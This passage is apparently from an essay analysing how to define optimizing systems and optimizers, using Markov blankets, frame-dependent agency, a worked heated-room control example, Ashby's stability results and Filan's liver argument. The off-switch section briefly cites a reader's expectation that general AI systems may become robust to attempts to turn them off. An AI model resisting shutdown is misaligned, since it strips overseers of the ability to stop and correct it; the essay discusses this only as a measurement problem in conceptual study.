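This weakens the contrast between the robot and the tree. The reader who suggested the theory expected the robot to score highly because its present state predicts its next one and the rest of the room adds little. The reader also argued that no subset of the tree's atoms achieves the target of the whole. These claims agree with Flint's view that the robot is separable from what it acts on and the tree is not, but the measures give that view little support. A tree's state today predicts its state tomorrow very well, and the position of a vase that nobody touches predicts its next position perfectly. The robot can't be informationally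 closed if it is to cope with someone moving the vase, because its next movement has to depend on the vase's new position, which the robot's own state could not have predicted. The robustness that makes the robot look like an optimizer therefore adds to its environmental determination.

### Blankets inside blankets

Another method is to look for variables that screen a part off from everything else. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. A *Markov blanket* of a part is a set of variables given which the part is conditionally independent of all remaining variables.

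Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, illustrate this with a network of seven nodes. The blanket of node 5 consists of nodes 2 and 3, which influence it directly, nodes 6 and 7, which it influences, and node 4. For an observer who knows these five, node 1 adds nothing:

$$P(5 \mid 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7) = P(5 \mid 2, 3, 4, 6, 7).$$

Kirchhoff and colleagues call node 4 one of the "parents' children". This is apparently a slip, since the standard definition includes the other parents of the node's children. These other parents belong in the blanket because once an observer knows an effect, learning about one of its causes also gives information about the others. For example, if an alarm goes off, learning that nobody was testing it makes a fire more likely.

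A living thing's blanket consists of sensory states, which carry influence from the outside world inwards, and active states, which carry influence from the interior outwards. In the heated room, the interior could be the thermostat's memory, with the thermometer's reading as a sensory state, the valve's opening as an active state and the air temperature as an external state.

This use of blankets comes from the *free energy principle*, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues. It holds that a system that preserves its blanket acts as if it were minimizing its free energy, which is an upper bound on the improbability, or "surprise", of what it senses. Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that blankets assemble into larger blankets. Organelles, cells, organs and organisms each have one, and slow changes at larger scales constrain faster changes at smaller scales. The outermost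 blanket may include parts of the local environment, so a living system's boundary need not be its skin.

Two clock pendulums hanging from a movable beam also have a Markov blanket between them, which is the beam. They tend to synchronize because each one moves the beam, and holding the beam still ends the coupling. Kirchhoff and colleagues accept the example but deny that the pendulums are autonomous. They reserve autonomy for systems that select actions by predicting the consequences.

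That restriction is necessary because every set of nodes in a network has a blanket, made up of the set's direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. Sometimes the blanket is every other node. A seven-node network has 126 candidate parts, and conditional independence alone gives no reason to prefer any of them, so something else is needed to explain why cells and organs are the parts that matter.

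### Maps and territories

Some authors claim that blankets are physical boundaries. According to *Multiscale integration*, the formalism gives a principled account of what is and isn't a system, and a cell's blanket is its outer membrane.

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that this confuses a model with the thing it models. They distinguish *Pearl blankets*, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, from *Friston blankets*. A Pearl blanket is a property of the variables in someone's model, whereas a Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between a system and its environment. In the pendulum example, if an analyst leaves the beam out of the model and connects the pendulums directly, each pendulum becomes the other's blanket, although the hardware is the same.

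Bruineberg and colleagues accept blankets as tools for describing a system, but they object to moving from the mathematics to a claim about where an organism or a mind ends. That claim requires further premises about how the model corresponds to the world, and it depends mostly on those premises. Their objection seems right, and it applies to any boundary that an analyst computes from a chosen list of variables.

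Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply that the distinction is helpful but too sharp, and that interpretations form a continuum from useful tool to real boundary. One could apply this idea by varying the model, since a blanket that remains under many reasonable choices of variables is better evidence of a physical boundary than one that disappears when somebody adds a beam. Another commentary, *There is no “inference within a model”*, argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for deciding whether the mind extends beyond the head.

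The free-energy literature does discuss something like target sets. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe an organism as restricting itself to a limited number of attracting states, so that an animal that can't swim keeps away from the riverbank. But we learn which states those are from the animal's behavior, not from its blanket. Turning a thermostat down from 20 °C to 15 °C changes the target set but not the connections between thermometer, controller, valve and air, so the blanket stays the same. Kirchhoff and colleagues also assume that the share of time an organism spends in a state equals its probability of being in that state, which fits poorly with a tree that is a sapling only once.

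### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) doubt that a system's behaviour can settle such matters. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and adopt four conditions for it from earlier work in philosophy and biology. They argue that nobody can check any of the four without making a prior commitment.

1. **The system has a boundary.** A person holding a stick may or may not include the stick, depending on what the person is doing with it. For a learning program, the boundary could enclose a whole neural network and its random-number generator, or only the network's last few layers. Quantities such as the program's optimal policy (its best rule for choosing actions) can change with the boundary.
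2. **The system is the source of its actions.** A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. To test this in a causal model, someone has to choose the variables, and the same system can contain an agent under one choice and none under another.
3. **The system has a goal.** Some goal fits any behaviour, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward function that is zero everywhere is also consistent with anything a system does. Excluding such goals requires an extra principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
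4. **The system adapts.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts. It isn't adaptive if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues call the four commitments together a *reference frame*. They conclude that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and that agreeing on one would still leave the other three commitments open. The target set comes from the frame's principle about goals, so the boundary doesn't determine it.

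The argument makes a good case that judgements of agency depend on choices, but a weaker case that those choices are arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues claim. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues do not yet offer such rules for agency. They leave a formal definition of frames and a proof of their claim to future research, along with the question of which frames are defensible. One option they mention, suggested by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work, is to prefer frames that help an observer predict or explain the system.

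Perturbations can also rule out some spurious goals. Abel and colleagues observe that even a broken thermostat whose output always sets a room to 20 °C could count as having that temperature as its goal. A thermostat that sends the same command whatever it measures may look like a working one in steady weather, but if someone leaves a window open, the room stays cold. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour leaves a system's reward underdetermined when nobody intervenes. For a given boundary and set of variables, interventions can narrow down the target set considerably, but they can't determine which boundary and variables to use.

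*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) both cite the argument. Two other 2026 papers instead look for agency in a system's own organization. *A Matter of Time* (2026) ties autonomy to a system regenerating the constraints that hold it together, as a cell does when it rebuilds its membrane, and goal-directedness to maintenance that favours the system's survival. This suggests a boundary around the processes that rebuild one another, and a target set made up of the states in which they can keep doing so. The heated room would not qualify, although it reliably returns to 20 °C, because its thermostat doesn't make its own sensors. The theory also requires the analyst to specify a scale, which is already part of a frame.

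*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to accounts that model agents from the outside. It proposes that an agent has its own laws at a coarse-grained level, which allow it to initiate actions and determine its goals. But it explicitly sets aside how a system determines its own boundary, so an analyst would still have to draw the boundary before applying the formalization.

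## Testing the whole and each part: a heated room

A constructed example, with round numbers chosen for convenience, is enough to test the heated room and its parts exactly. It is 10 °C outside. Time is in minutes, $T$ is the room's temperature in °C, $v$ is the valve's opening, and $u$ is the opening that the controller commands:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -0.1(T - 10) + v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -10(v - u), \qquad u = 1 + 0.5(20 - T).$$

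Each minute, heat loss cools the room by a tenth of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. A valve opening of 1 supplies enough heat to warm the room by 1 °C per minute if no heat leaks out. The valve's positioner closes the gap between $v$ and $u$ very quickly. The controller commands an opening of 1 at 20 °C and adds 0.5 for each degree below that. The example ignores the limits of real valves, so $v$ can take any value. When $v$ is negative, the valve draws heat out of the room.

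### Three candidates pass

The whole system has two variables, $T$ and $v$. It is at rest when neither is changing, which requires $v = u$ and $v = 0.1(T - 10)$. Together these give $0.6T = 12$, so the only resting state is $T = 20$ and $v = 1$. To see whether the system gets there, let $x = T - 20$ and $y = v - 1$ be the deviations from rest. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -0.1x + y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -5x - 10y.$$

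The solutions are combinations of two exponentials, $e^{\lambda t}$, whose rates $\lambda$ (the eigenvalues) satisfy $\lambda^2 + 10.1\lambda + 6 = 0$, which gives about −0.63 and −9.47. Both rates are negative, so every deviation dies away and the basin is the entire configuration space. The slower rate determines how long this takes, with a time constant of about 1.6 minutes, the time in which a deviation shrinks to 37% of its size.

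The valve alone has only one variable, $v$. It settles at $u$ from any starting value when the signal $u$ is constant, with a time constant of six seconds.

The third candidate is the air in the room with the valve locked at 1. Its equation becomes

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -0.1(T - 10) + 1 = -0.1(T - 20),$$

so the temperature still settles at 20 °C from any start. It just takes longer, with a time constant of 10 minutes. The table compares the two versions of the room after someone lets in cold air and the temperature drops to 15 °C.

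| Minutes since the drop | Controller working | Valve locked at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 °C | 15.0 °C |
| 1 | 17.2 °C | 15.5 °C |
| 5 | 19.8 °C | 17.0 °C |
| 10 | 20.0 °C | 18.2 °C |
| 30 | 20.0 °C | 19.8 °C |

The whole system passes the test, and so do two of its parts. We can't apply the test to the controller, which most people would probably pick as the optimizer. In these equations it is a formula, with no state of its own that we could disturb to see whether it returns. If we add its setpoint of 20 as a third variable, that variable fails because it stays wherever someone puts it.

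### What a push on the temperature leaves hidden

The controller makes recovery about six times faster, but an observer who only changes $T$ and watches it return can't tell that the controller is responsible. A draughty room with no controller, which loses heat 6.3 times as fast and has a constant heater 6.3 times as strong, would also settle at 20 °C with a time constant of 1.6 minutes. If both rooms start at 15 °C, their temperatures never differ by more than about a quarter of a degree.

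The room can also count as an optimizing system when its controller is harmful. Suppose an electrician connects the controller backwards and at a tenth of its strength, so that $u = 1 - 0.05(20 - T)$. It now reduces the heat when the room is cold. The room still returns to 20 °C, because the leak through the walls is strong enough to overcome the controller, but the time constant is 20 minutes, twice as long as with the valve locked.

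The reason is that the example gives the controller little to do. An opening of 1 happens to be exactly what the room needs at 20 °C when it is 10 °C outside, and a cold night would upset that coincidence. Suppose instead that the room contains machines that give off more heat as they get hotter, adding $0.2(T - 20)$ to the rate of warming. With the valve locked at 1, the temperature now obeys

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = 0.1(T - 20).$$

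A room at 21 °C drifts further from 20 °C, and the deviation doubles about every seven minutes. With the original controller working, the same room returns to 20 °C with a time constant of 2.4 minutes. Pushing the temperature away from 20 °C distinguishes the two cases, but only because the tester can compare the room with and without the controller.

### When a part's success carries over to the whole

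One kind of part always passes its success on. Let $p$ be the state of a part and $r$ the state of everything else, and suppose that $r$ never affects $p$. If $p$ moves from a basin $B$ to a target set $A$, the whole moves from the states with $p$ in $B$ to the states with $p$ in $A$, whatever $r$ does in the meantime. With $N$ possible values of $r$, the ratio of basin to target is

$$\frac{|B| \times N}{|A| \times N} = \frac{|B|}{|A|},$$

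exactly the ratio for the part alone.

The two distant planets on course to collide are such a part. The reader who imagined them concluded that they make the entire universe an optimizing system, because it reaches a state in which they have collided from a wide range of starting states, but did not find this alarming. Classical mechanics describes each particle with six numbers, three for position and three for momentum, so the planets and the Earth take up separate dimensions of one space. An analyst can split the universe into parts by grouping these dimensions.

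That advice is sensible, and it also suggests a way to check any claim that a whole is an optimizing system. If the whole's target set restricts only the variables of one independent part, the rest of the whole should not count as part of the optimizing system. Otherwise, a city with one heated room would count as an optimizing system for that room's temperature.

The psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby gave an experimental test for independence in *Design for a Brain* (1952). To find out whether $A$ directly affects $B$, the experimenter holds all other variables constant, starts $A$ at two different values and sees whether $B$ behaves differently. In the heated room, the temperature affects the valve through the controller, and the valve affects the temperature through the radiator. Neither part is independent, so the guarantee doesn't apply to either.

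The whole can fail to settle even when each part still settles on its own. Suppose the electrician connects the controller backwards at full strength, so that $u = 1 - 0.5(20 - T)$. The valve still settles at any constant signal, and the air still settles at 20 °C with the valve locked at 1. But the eigenvalues of the whole are now about 0.38 and −10.48, and the positive one makes any deviation in temperature double about every 1.8 minutes. A room that starts at 21 °C with the valve at 1 is above 60 °C ten minutes later.

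Ashby used a gas thermostat to make the same point. Its temperature swells or shrinks a capsule, which moves a lever, which turns a gas tap, and so on until the loop returns to the temperature. He counted six effects around this loop. A designer can set five of them and still not know whether the device will be stable, because that depends on how the sixth fits the others. He concluded that stability belongs to the combination and not to any of the parts.

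His most striking example has three variables. The coefficients below play the same role as those for $x$ and $y$ in the heated room, with each row giving one variable's rate of change:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -3 & -2 & 2 \\ -6 & -5 & 6 \\ -5 & 2 & -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each variable settles with the other two held constant, because the numbers on the diagonal are negative. So does each pair with the third held constant. But the three together are unstable, which tests of the single variables and pairs would not reveal. One eigenvalue is about +0.27, so small deviations double roughly every 2.5 units of time.

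The reader with the planets had asked what tends to happen when two optimizing systems that reach their targets independently come into contact. Ashby's figures show that the stability of the parts is some evidence that a small whole is stable, though well short of proof. If all the coefficients are drawn at random from the same range, centred on zero, a system of two variables is stable with probability 1/4. If both variables are known to settle alone, the probability rises to 3/4. Ashby therefore slightly overstated the case when he said that knowing both systems were stable when separate reveals nothing about the combination. For larger systems assembled at random, his trials suggested that stability is rare, and he advised assuming that a large system is unstable until there is evidence otherwise.

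### A whole that passes when its parts fail

In the room with the machines, the whole passes although one of its parts fails. A whole can also pass when both its halves fail. Suppose two such rooms, A and B, are next door to each other, and a plumber has mistakenly put each room's valve and controller in a cupboard in the other room. The connections are still correct, and both rooms return to 20 °C.

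Suppose a tester draws the boundary along the walls and tests everything in room A while holding everything in room B constant. The valve in A's cupboard receives a constant signal and settles. But the valve that heats room A is in room B and can't respond, so the temperature in A runs away. Room B fails in the same way. Each half is unstable even though the building as a whole is stable. If the boundary instead follows the pipes and wires, so that each room is grouped with the valve that heats it, both halves pass. The failures in the first tests were real, but they depend more on where the tester put the boundary than on the heating.

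Even in this building some part always passes, since either valve settles when its signal is constant. This follows from Ashby's tests, which require the diagonal coefficients of a stable linear system that changes continuously to add up to a negative number. At least one coefficient must therefore be negative, and the corresponding variable settles with the others held constant. In the original heated room the diagonal adds up to −10.1, with −10 from the valve and −0.1 from the leak through the walls.

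If a system changes in steps, not even one part has to pass. Take two quantities with the rule

$$x \to 2x - 4y, \qquad y \to x - 2y.$$

From $x = 5$ and $y = 3$, the next state is $x = -2$ and $y = -1$, and the one after that is zero for both. Every starting state reaches zero in two steps, so the whole system has an attractor with an unlimited basin. But if someone holds $y$ at 0, $x$ doubles at each step, and if someone holds $x$ at 0, $y$ doubles and changes sign at each step. If the held quantity is fixed at some other value, the free one still moves away from its resting point, so neither part has an attractor by itself.

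Making a part better at its own task can also ruin the whole. In the room with the machines, suppose someone fits a spring that pulls the valve towards 1, so that

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -10(v - u) - s(v - 1).$$

With a constant signal, a stronger spring makes the valve settle faster, so the valve does better in its own test. But once $s$ exceeds 40, and the spring is more than four times as strong as the positioner, the temperature runs away. The spring keeps the valve so close to 1 that the valve can't respond to a warm room. Ashby gives an abstract case of the same effect, in which a system becomes unstable because one variable has become more stable.

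Perhaps it is better, then, to leave the parts in place and watch them there. If the whole has a target set with a single state, each variable must come to rest at its own value in that state, so in steady weather the valve returns to 1. This no longer holds for a larger target set. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, describe a chemical system in which substances $a$ and $b$ turn into each other, $b$ produces a third substance $x$, and $a$ breaks $x$ down. With all the rate constants set to 1,

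$$\frac{da}{dt} = b - a, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a - b, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = b - ax.$$

Starting with four units of $a$ and no $b$, the system ends with two units of each, and $x$ settles at 1. If someone then adds six units of $a$, the system ends with five units of each, and $x$ returns to 1. The amounts of $a$ and $b$ don't return to two each because their total stays at ten. Only their ratio recovers, and $x$ depends only on that ratio. An observer who watched $a$ within the system would therefore see no target, even though $x$ needs $a$ to return to its own target.

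### The off-switch objection

All these tests assume that the tester knows which perturbations to try, so they face the objection, raised by a reader of Flint's essay, that nobody can judge the size of a perturbation, such as flicking an AI system's off switch, without already knowing which subsystems optimize. That reader preferred to define optimization by the kind of computation a system performs.

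The heated room has the same problem. If someone flicks a switch on the controller that sets $u$ to 0, the valve closes and the room cools to 10 °C. Flicking the switch takes less than a joule. Warming 50 cubic metres of air by 5 °C takes about 300,000 joules, yet the room returns to its previous temperature within minutes. If perturbations are measured by energy, the room recovers from a large one but not from a far smaller one.

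One reply is to list perturbations variable by variable instead of measuring them all on a single scale. The table does this for the original room without machines. In each case, someone makes the change once and then leaves the room alone.

| Change | Controller working | Valve locked at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| warm or cool the air by any amount | returns to 20 °C | returns to 20 °C |
| move the valve to 3 | returns to 20 °C, after rising by less than 0.2 °C | settles at 40 °C |
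| make the thermometer read 2 °C too high | settles at 18.3 °C | stays at 20 °C |
| turn the controller off | settles at 10 °C | stays at 20 °C |
| connect the controller backwards | runs away after the slightest disturbance | stays at 20 °C |

Anyone can fill in this table by experiment without first deciding what the optimizer is, so the reply works for the question of whether the room is an optimizing system. It isn't circular to say that the room has a target of 20 °C with respect to changes in the air and the valve, but not in the switch or the wiring. We say similar things about ordinary objects, for example that a pencil standing on its flat end can stay upright after a tilt of one degree but not of five.

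The reply works less well for the question of how robust the room is. The room with the locked valve withstands four of the five changes and the room with the controller only two, but that count is not a good reason to lock the valve. A row for cold weather would favour the controller, and any number of rows favouring either version could be added. Without counting, one system is clearly more robust than another only if it withstands everything the other does and more. Neither version of the room meets that standard. Flint's ball with a robot to help it doesn't meet it either, because the robot adds weak points of its own. By this standard, Flint went too far in calling that system more robust than the ball alone.

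One possible solution is to weight each change by how often it happens. People open windows every day and rewire thermostats perhaps once in ten years, so a room that copes with draughts scores well. This avoids the circularity, because a tester can count open windows without knowing what optimizes. But the score then depends on the household's habits as well as on the room. The weighting also works badly for the AI system in the objection, because people may leave its switch alone for years and then urgently need it to work. Another of Flint's readers expected AI systems to become robust to more kinds of perturbation as they become more general, possibly including attempts to turn them off. If that happened, a score that gave the switch almost no weight would barely change, while a list would show the difference in one row.

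The list also depends on which variables are in the description. Ashby points out that an analyst can treat a constant quantity either as a parameter outside the system or as a variable inside it that never changes by itself, and he regards these as two descriptions of the same facts. Treating the switch as a parameter gives two systems, with targets of 20 °C and 10 °C, and flicking the switch replaces one with the other. If the switch is a variable, there is one system with two basins, and flicking the switch moves it between them. An analyst who chooses the first description can leave the switch off the list and report that the room recovers from everything.

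Busseniers and colleagues offer a finer vocabulary for this. They separate changes of state, changes in the rates of the processes, and changes in structure that add or remove a process. Their simplest case is a substance that appears at a constant rate $k_1$ and disappears at a rate proportional to its amount $a$:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = k_1 - k_2 a.$$

The amount settles at $k_1/k_2$ and returns there after some of the substance is added. Changing $k_1$ or $k_2$ changes the level at which it settles. Setting $k_1$ to zero stops production, so the substance runs out, and setting $k_2$ to zero makes it accumulate without limit.

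When the valve is locked, the air in the room follows the same equation, with $k_1 = 1 + v$ and $k_2 = 0.1$. Moving the valve from 1 to 3 therefore changes a rate in that system and raises the resting point from 20 °C to 40 °C. In the whole system, $v$ is one of the variables, so the same movement changes only the state, and the room recovers. The three kinds of change are useful for describing a result, but a tester has to choose the system's boundary before sorting perturbations into them.

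Even a complete list wouldn't pick out the optimizer. Suppose someone cuts the pipe that carries hot water from the valve to the radiator. The room cools to 10 °C, just as it does when someone turns off the controller, although this time the valve opens to 6 in response to the cold. Both changes stop the room from reaching its target, but nobody would call the pipe the optimizer.

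## Whether any part should be called the optimizer

The pipe that carries hot water to the radiator resembles a well-known example from Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher. Some definitions of optimization compare what happens when a system is present with what happens when it is absent. In 2018 Filan pointed out that these definitions make his liver an optimizer of his bank balance, because without it he would be dead and earn nothing. He thought this was plainly wrong. Hardly anyone disagrees, but people do disagree about what the mistake is.

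### The argument from the liver

Filan argues against the definition that a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. His first example is a lid on a bottle of water. Without the lid, the water would evaporate or spill, so by this definition the lid optimizes for water staying in the bottle. Filan thinks the lid is just a rigid object, designed by someone who wanted the water to stay there.

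He admits that this example isn't very compelling. A defender of the definition can add that a thing counts as an optimizer only if no simpler description of it is available, and "a rigid object of a certain shape" is simpler. The addition makes Filan uneasy, because a system might choose badly in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code, and he thinks it should still count. But he also offers the liver, where the addition doesn't help. The argument runs as follows:

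1. The liver is a complex physical system with no short description.
2. If it were missing or behaved very differently, Filan would die, and his bank balance would be much lower.
3. If the rest of his body works as it does now, it is hard to imagine anything the liver could do that would make the balance much higher.
4. By the definition, the liver is therefore optimizing his bank balance, and doing it about as well as possible.
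5. But it isn't. It clears toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals needed for digestion.

Filan traces the link between his liver and his money to evolution, which is roughly an optimization process. Evolution produced livers because they help bodies survive and reproduce, and he needs a working body to earn a salary. He concluded that a better definition would have to refer to a system's internal workings.

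The third step is the weakest. Suppose a drug trial pays £5,000 to volunteers whose livers break down alcohol unusually slowly. A liver that optimized income would slow down for the screening test, while Filan's would work at its usual rate. The example weakens the step, because it shows that the liver could do something to raise his bank balance. But it supports the conclusion, because his liver keeps doing its chemical work even when that loses him money.

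### With the liver and without it

Filan had two particular definitions in mind. One comes from *Measuring Optimization Power*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, measures how improbable a good outcome would be without any optimization. Someone first ranks the possible outcomes by preference. If a random choice among them has probability $p$ of being at least as good as the actual outcome, the optimization power in bits is

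$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}.$$

The formula applies to an outcome and has no term for the liver or any other part. To score the liver, someone has to decide what to put in its place. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, includes this decision in its general setup as a default distribution, which describes what to expect under no action or a default action.

It isn't clear what the default action of a liver would be. Suppose we replace Filan's liver with random tissue, and only one replacement in 1,024 leaves him with as much money at the end of the year. The liver then scores 10 bits. If we instead replace it with a healthy donor liver, and ignore the operation, his balance is the same whichever donor we choose, so $p$ is 1 and the score is zero. His heart might also score 10 bits against random tissue, but removing both organs would cost him no more than removing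 either one, so the scores can't be shares of the credit for his income.

In the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*, a commenter imagined telling the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot would then have more optimization power than Einstein, without having become any cleverer. Yudkowsky did not equate intelligence with a raw number of bits, and a high score can come from a password or a liver as well as from a plan.

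The other definition holds up better than Filan's argument suggests. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, wanted to work out the preferences of any structure in a cellular automaton, so that an ethical theory could add them up. For a structure $s$ and a utility function $u$, which assigns a value to every possible history of the world, he uses Bayes' theorem:

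$$P(u \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(s)}.$$

Here $P(s \mid u)$ is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximize $u$ would have picked $s$. The prior $P(u)$ is lower for complicated utility functions. $P(s \mid u)$ is lower when many other structures would serve $u$ equally well, because the chooser could have picked any of them. Oesterheld's example is entropy, which increases with or without almost any structure, so its increase is poor evidence of what the structure prefers.

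A healthy liver is a good choice for someone who wants Filan to be rich, but it is about equally good for someone who wants him to write novels, give all his money away or simply stay alive. When the liver is equally probable under two goals, the formula keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the prior. If the prior halves with each extra bit of description, and a high bank balance takes ten more bits to describe than a living body, then survival is 1,024 times as probable a goal as wealth. Oesterheld treats goals as competing hypotheses whose probabilities add up to one, so wealth has a probability of less than 0.1%.

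His formula works less well for the lid, because he deliberately treats "$u$ is the structure's goal" and "$u$ was the goal of whoever chose the structure" as the same hypothesis. Filan's complaint about the lid is that they differ.

One reader tried to keep the comparison by using it to define a weaker property, being "downstream from an optimizer". Filan replied that the Earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be far fewer Holiday Inns without the crust. The reader then added the condition that the optimizer must have helped to cause the thing. This excludes the crust, but it makes the answer for a liver depend on where the liver came from rather than on what it does.

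The comparison can also miss a real optimizer. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adapts a thought experiment from moral philosophy in which someone commits a murder freely, although a hidden brain chip would have forced him to if he had decided against it. Filan imagines playing Go and choosing moves that make him more likely to win. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he plays very badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would improve his side's chances of winning, but he obviously isn't trying to lose.

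A heated room with a spare thermostat presents the same problem. If a better thermostat takes over whenever the main one fails, removing the main one does no harm, even if it has controlled the temperature all winter.

### Flint's answer

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint draws the boundary around the person, the whole economy and the rest of the world. The basin contains the configurations in which the person is healthy, liver included, and wants to make money. The target set contains those in which the person's bank balance is high. Flint notes that the balance has no upper limit, so it keeps rising and the system never settles at a fixed point. A definite target set therefore needs a threshold, say £100,000.

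Flint counts the whole system as an optimizing system because a person who loses a job can look for another, and one whose wallet is stolen can earn the money again. Liver failure simply takes the system out of its basin of attraction. He thinks the question of which part does the optimizing generally has no answer. We can identify parts that the system needs, but we can't expect to find a sharply defined part that optimizes the rest. He recommends dropping the concept of an optimizer and asking only about the overall system.

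He supports this with two analogies. He asks which body is doing the orbiting when a planet orbits a star, and whether the fuel pump is the true "engine of locomotion" in a car that can't move without it.

The first analogy works fairly well. The planet and the star pull on each other equally hard, and both move around their common centre of mass, so neither alone drives the orbit. But the Sun is about 333,000 times as heavy as the Earth and moves proportionally less, so it is reasonable to say that the Earth goes round the Sun. An orbit is also rather unlike the liver, because Flint uses it as an example of something with no tendency to recover from a push.

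The fuel pump is a worse choice, because the question of whether it is the engine of locomotion has an answer, which is that the engine is. Flint refuses to answer on the grounds that no single part is uniquely responsible, and it's true that an engine can't move a car without fuel, wheels and a road. But a mechanic can still distinguish the part that turns fuel into motion from the part that delivers the fuel, even though the car needs both.

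Flint accepts this kind of distinction for the robot and its vase, and calls the robot the engine of optimization. He does not extend it to parts of the robot. He says it would be wrong to call the memory registers that hold the robot's code the "true" engine, because they do nothing without the rest of the machine. His conclusion is milder than his advice to dissolve the concept. He says "optimizer" is still useful in designing intelligent systems, but warns against treating the word as basic or expecting "is X an optimizer?" always to have an answer.

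So he generally refuses to call a part the optimizer but makes exceptions, and he needs a way to distinguish the robot from the liver. Duality doesn't provide one. If the engine is the part whose damage stops the system, the liver counts as part of the engine, since Filan can recover from a theft but not from liver failure.

Filan thinks Flint's definition gives the right result for the Go player, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent. That reading is generous, because the definition can classify the player, the board and the opponent together as an optimizing system for a win, but it doesn't pick out the player. If Shin is inside the boundary too, the system just becomes more robust.

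### Is it good to lose the question?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who drafted a summary of Flint's essay for the *Alignment Newsletter*, thinks it is an advantage that we can no longer ask what is doing the optimization. He argues that people who always expect an answer end up with confusing results such as the money-making liver. He also likes not having to separate the agent from its environment, since that distinction tends to break down when examined closely.

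But Shah's own proposals in the discussion raise a version of the question again. He suggests that an object *solves a task* if adding it to the task's environment turns that environment into an optimizing system for the task's target. If the environment is the economy and a body without its liver, adding the liver produces an optimizing system for money, so by this definition the liver solves the task of making money.

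Shah noticed a similar difficulty with accounting software, which forms an optimizing system for correct accounts when a human uses it. He tentatively proposed requiring that the system also withstand changes in the human's behaviour. This excludes the liver, because if Filan took a vow of poverty, his liver would not keep up his income. But the requirement may exclude too much, since a robot that follows instructions will also stop delivering the vase if its owner tells it to.

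A more radical view is that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphize things. The reader who defended it compared bacteria with the bubbles in a pot of boiling water, which appear, travel, grow, split and vanish. The reader argued that nobody takes the bubbles for agents, because we know how they work and can make more whenever we like. Someone objected that an algorithm can still be an optimization algorithm even if we understand it completely and can reproduce it at will. The objection seems right, because the square-root program returns to √2 whether or not we have read every line of it.

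### An optimizer for what?

Flint had thought Filan was asking whether the liver is an optimizer at all. Filan replied in the comments that it clearly is one, because it does various jobs fairly reliably and helps keep the body's internal conditions steady. He had only meant to deny that it optimizes his income.

The liver does pass Flint's test for a suitable target. Surgeons can remove more than half of a healthy liver, and the rest grows back to roughly the original size. The liver depends on the body for blood and nutrients, but the valve isn't self-sufficient either.

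Filan's reply suggests a rule that any claim that "X is an optimizer" should end with "for target Q". The table applies this rule to some of the cases so far.

| X | Q | Is X an optimizer for Q? |
|---|---|---|
| Filan's liver | its normal size | yes |
| Filan's liver | a high bank balance | no, according to Filan |
| Filan with the economy | a high bank balance | yes |
| the valve with its positioner | the opening that matches the signal | yes |
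| the heated room | 20 °C | yes |

The liver and the person both qualify as optimizers because they have different targets. The same is true of the valve and the room. The question "Which of them is the optimizer?" seemed to have one answer only because it left out the target. Under the rule, we also don't have to choose a level. A whole can be an optimizer for one thing while its parts are optimizers for several others, just as a fuel system can hold its pressure steady in a car that has no particular destination.

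Someone still has to fill in Q, and there may be several reasonable ways to do it. One of Filan's readers suggested using *mediation*: the liver affects the bank balance only by affecting health, so we should call it an optimizer of health. The same reader saw that this could go too far, because health is itself an effect of what the liver does to the blood, and if we keep moving to more immediate effects, everything becomes an optimizer of exactly what it physically does. We need some preference for simple targets to stop this, but what is simple depends on the observer. "Health" may be the simplest description for most people, while a doctor may find the list of chemical tasks just as simple and more informative.

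Another reader proposed looking at what the system senses. A liver responds to the contents of the blood and gets no information about the bank account. Similarly, the valve's positioner measures the valve and not the air, so this is a useful check on something that is supposed to correct errors. But it is stricter than Flint's definition, which a ball in a valley meets even though it senses nothing.

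Filling in Q from results alone can also go wrong when an agent is mistaken. In a reply to the Go example, a commenter imagined Alice, who has spent her life in a room with one button. People outside have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates paintings, when it actually destroys them. Alice loves paintings, so she keeps pressing. Judged by results, the target of the room with Alice in it is the destruction of paintings, but it would be odd to say that Alice has that goal. The commenter thought that avoiding this result requires either knowing what Alice believes or averaging over the worlds that fit her evidence, and that someone has to choose the probabilities used in the averaging.

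The rule doesn't help when a whole and its part are both candidates for the same target. A robot and a vase together reach the state where the vase is on the table, but most people would call the robot the optimizer for that state. Similarly, a car with cruise control returns to 100 km/h after a hill, but most people would credit the cruise control.

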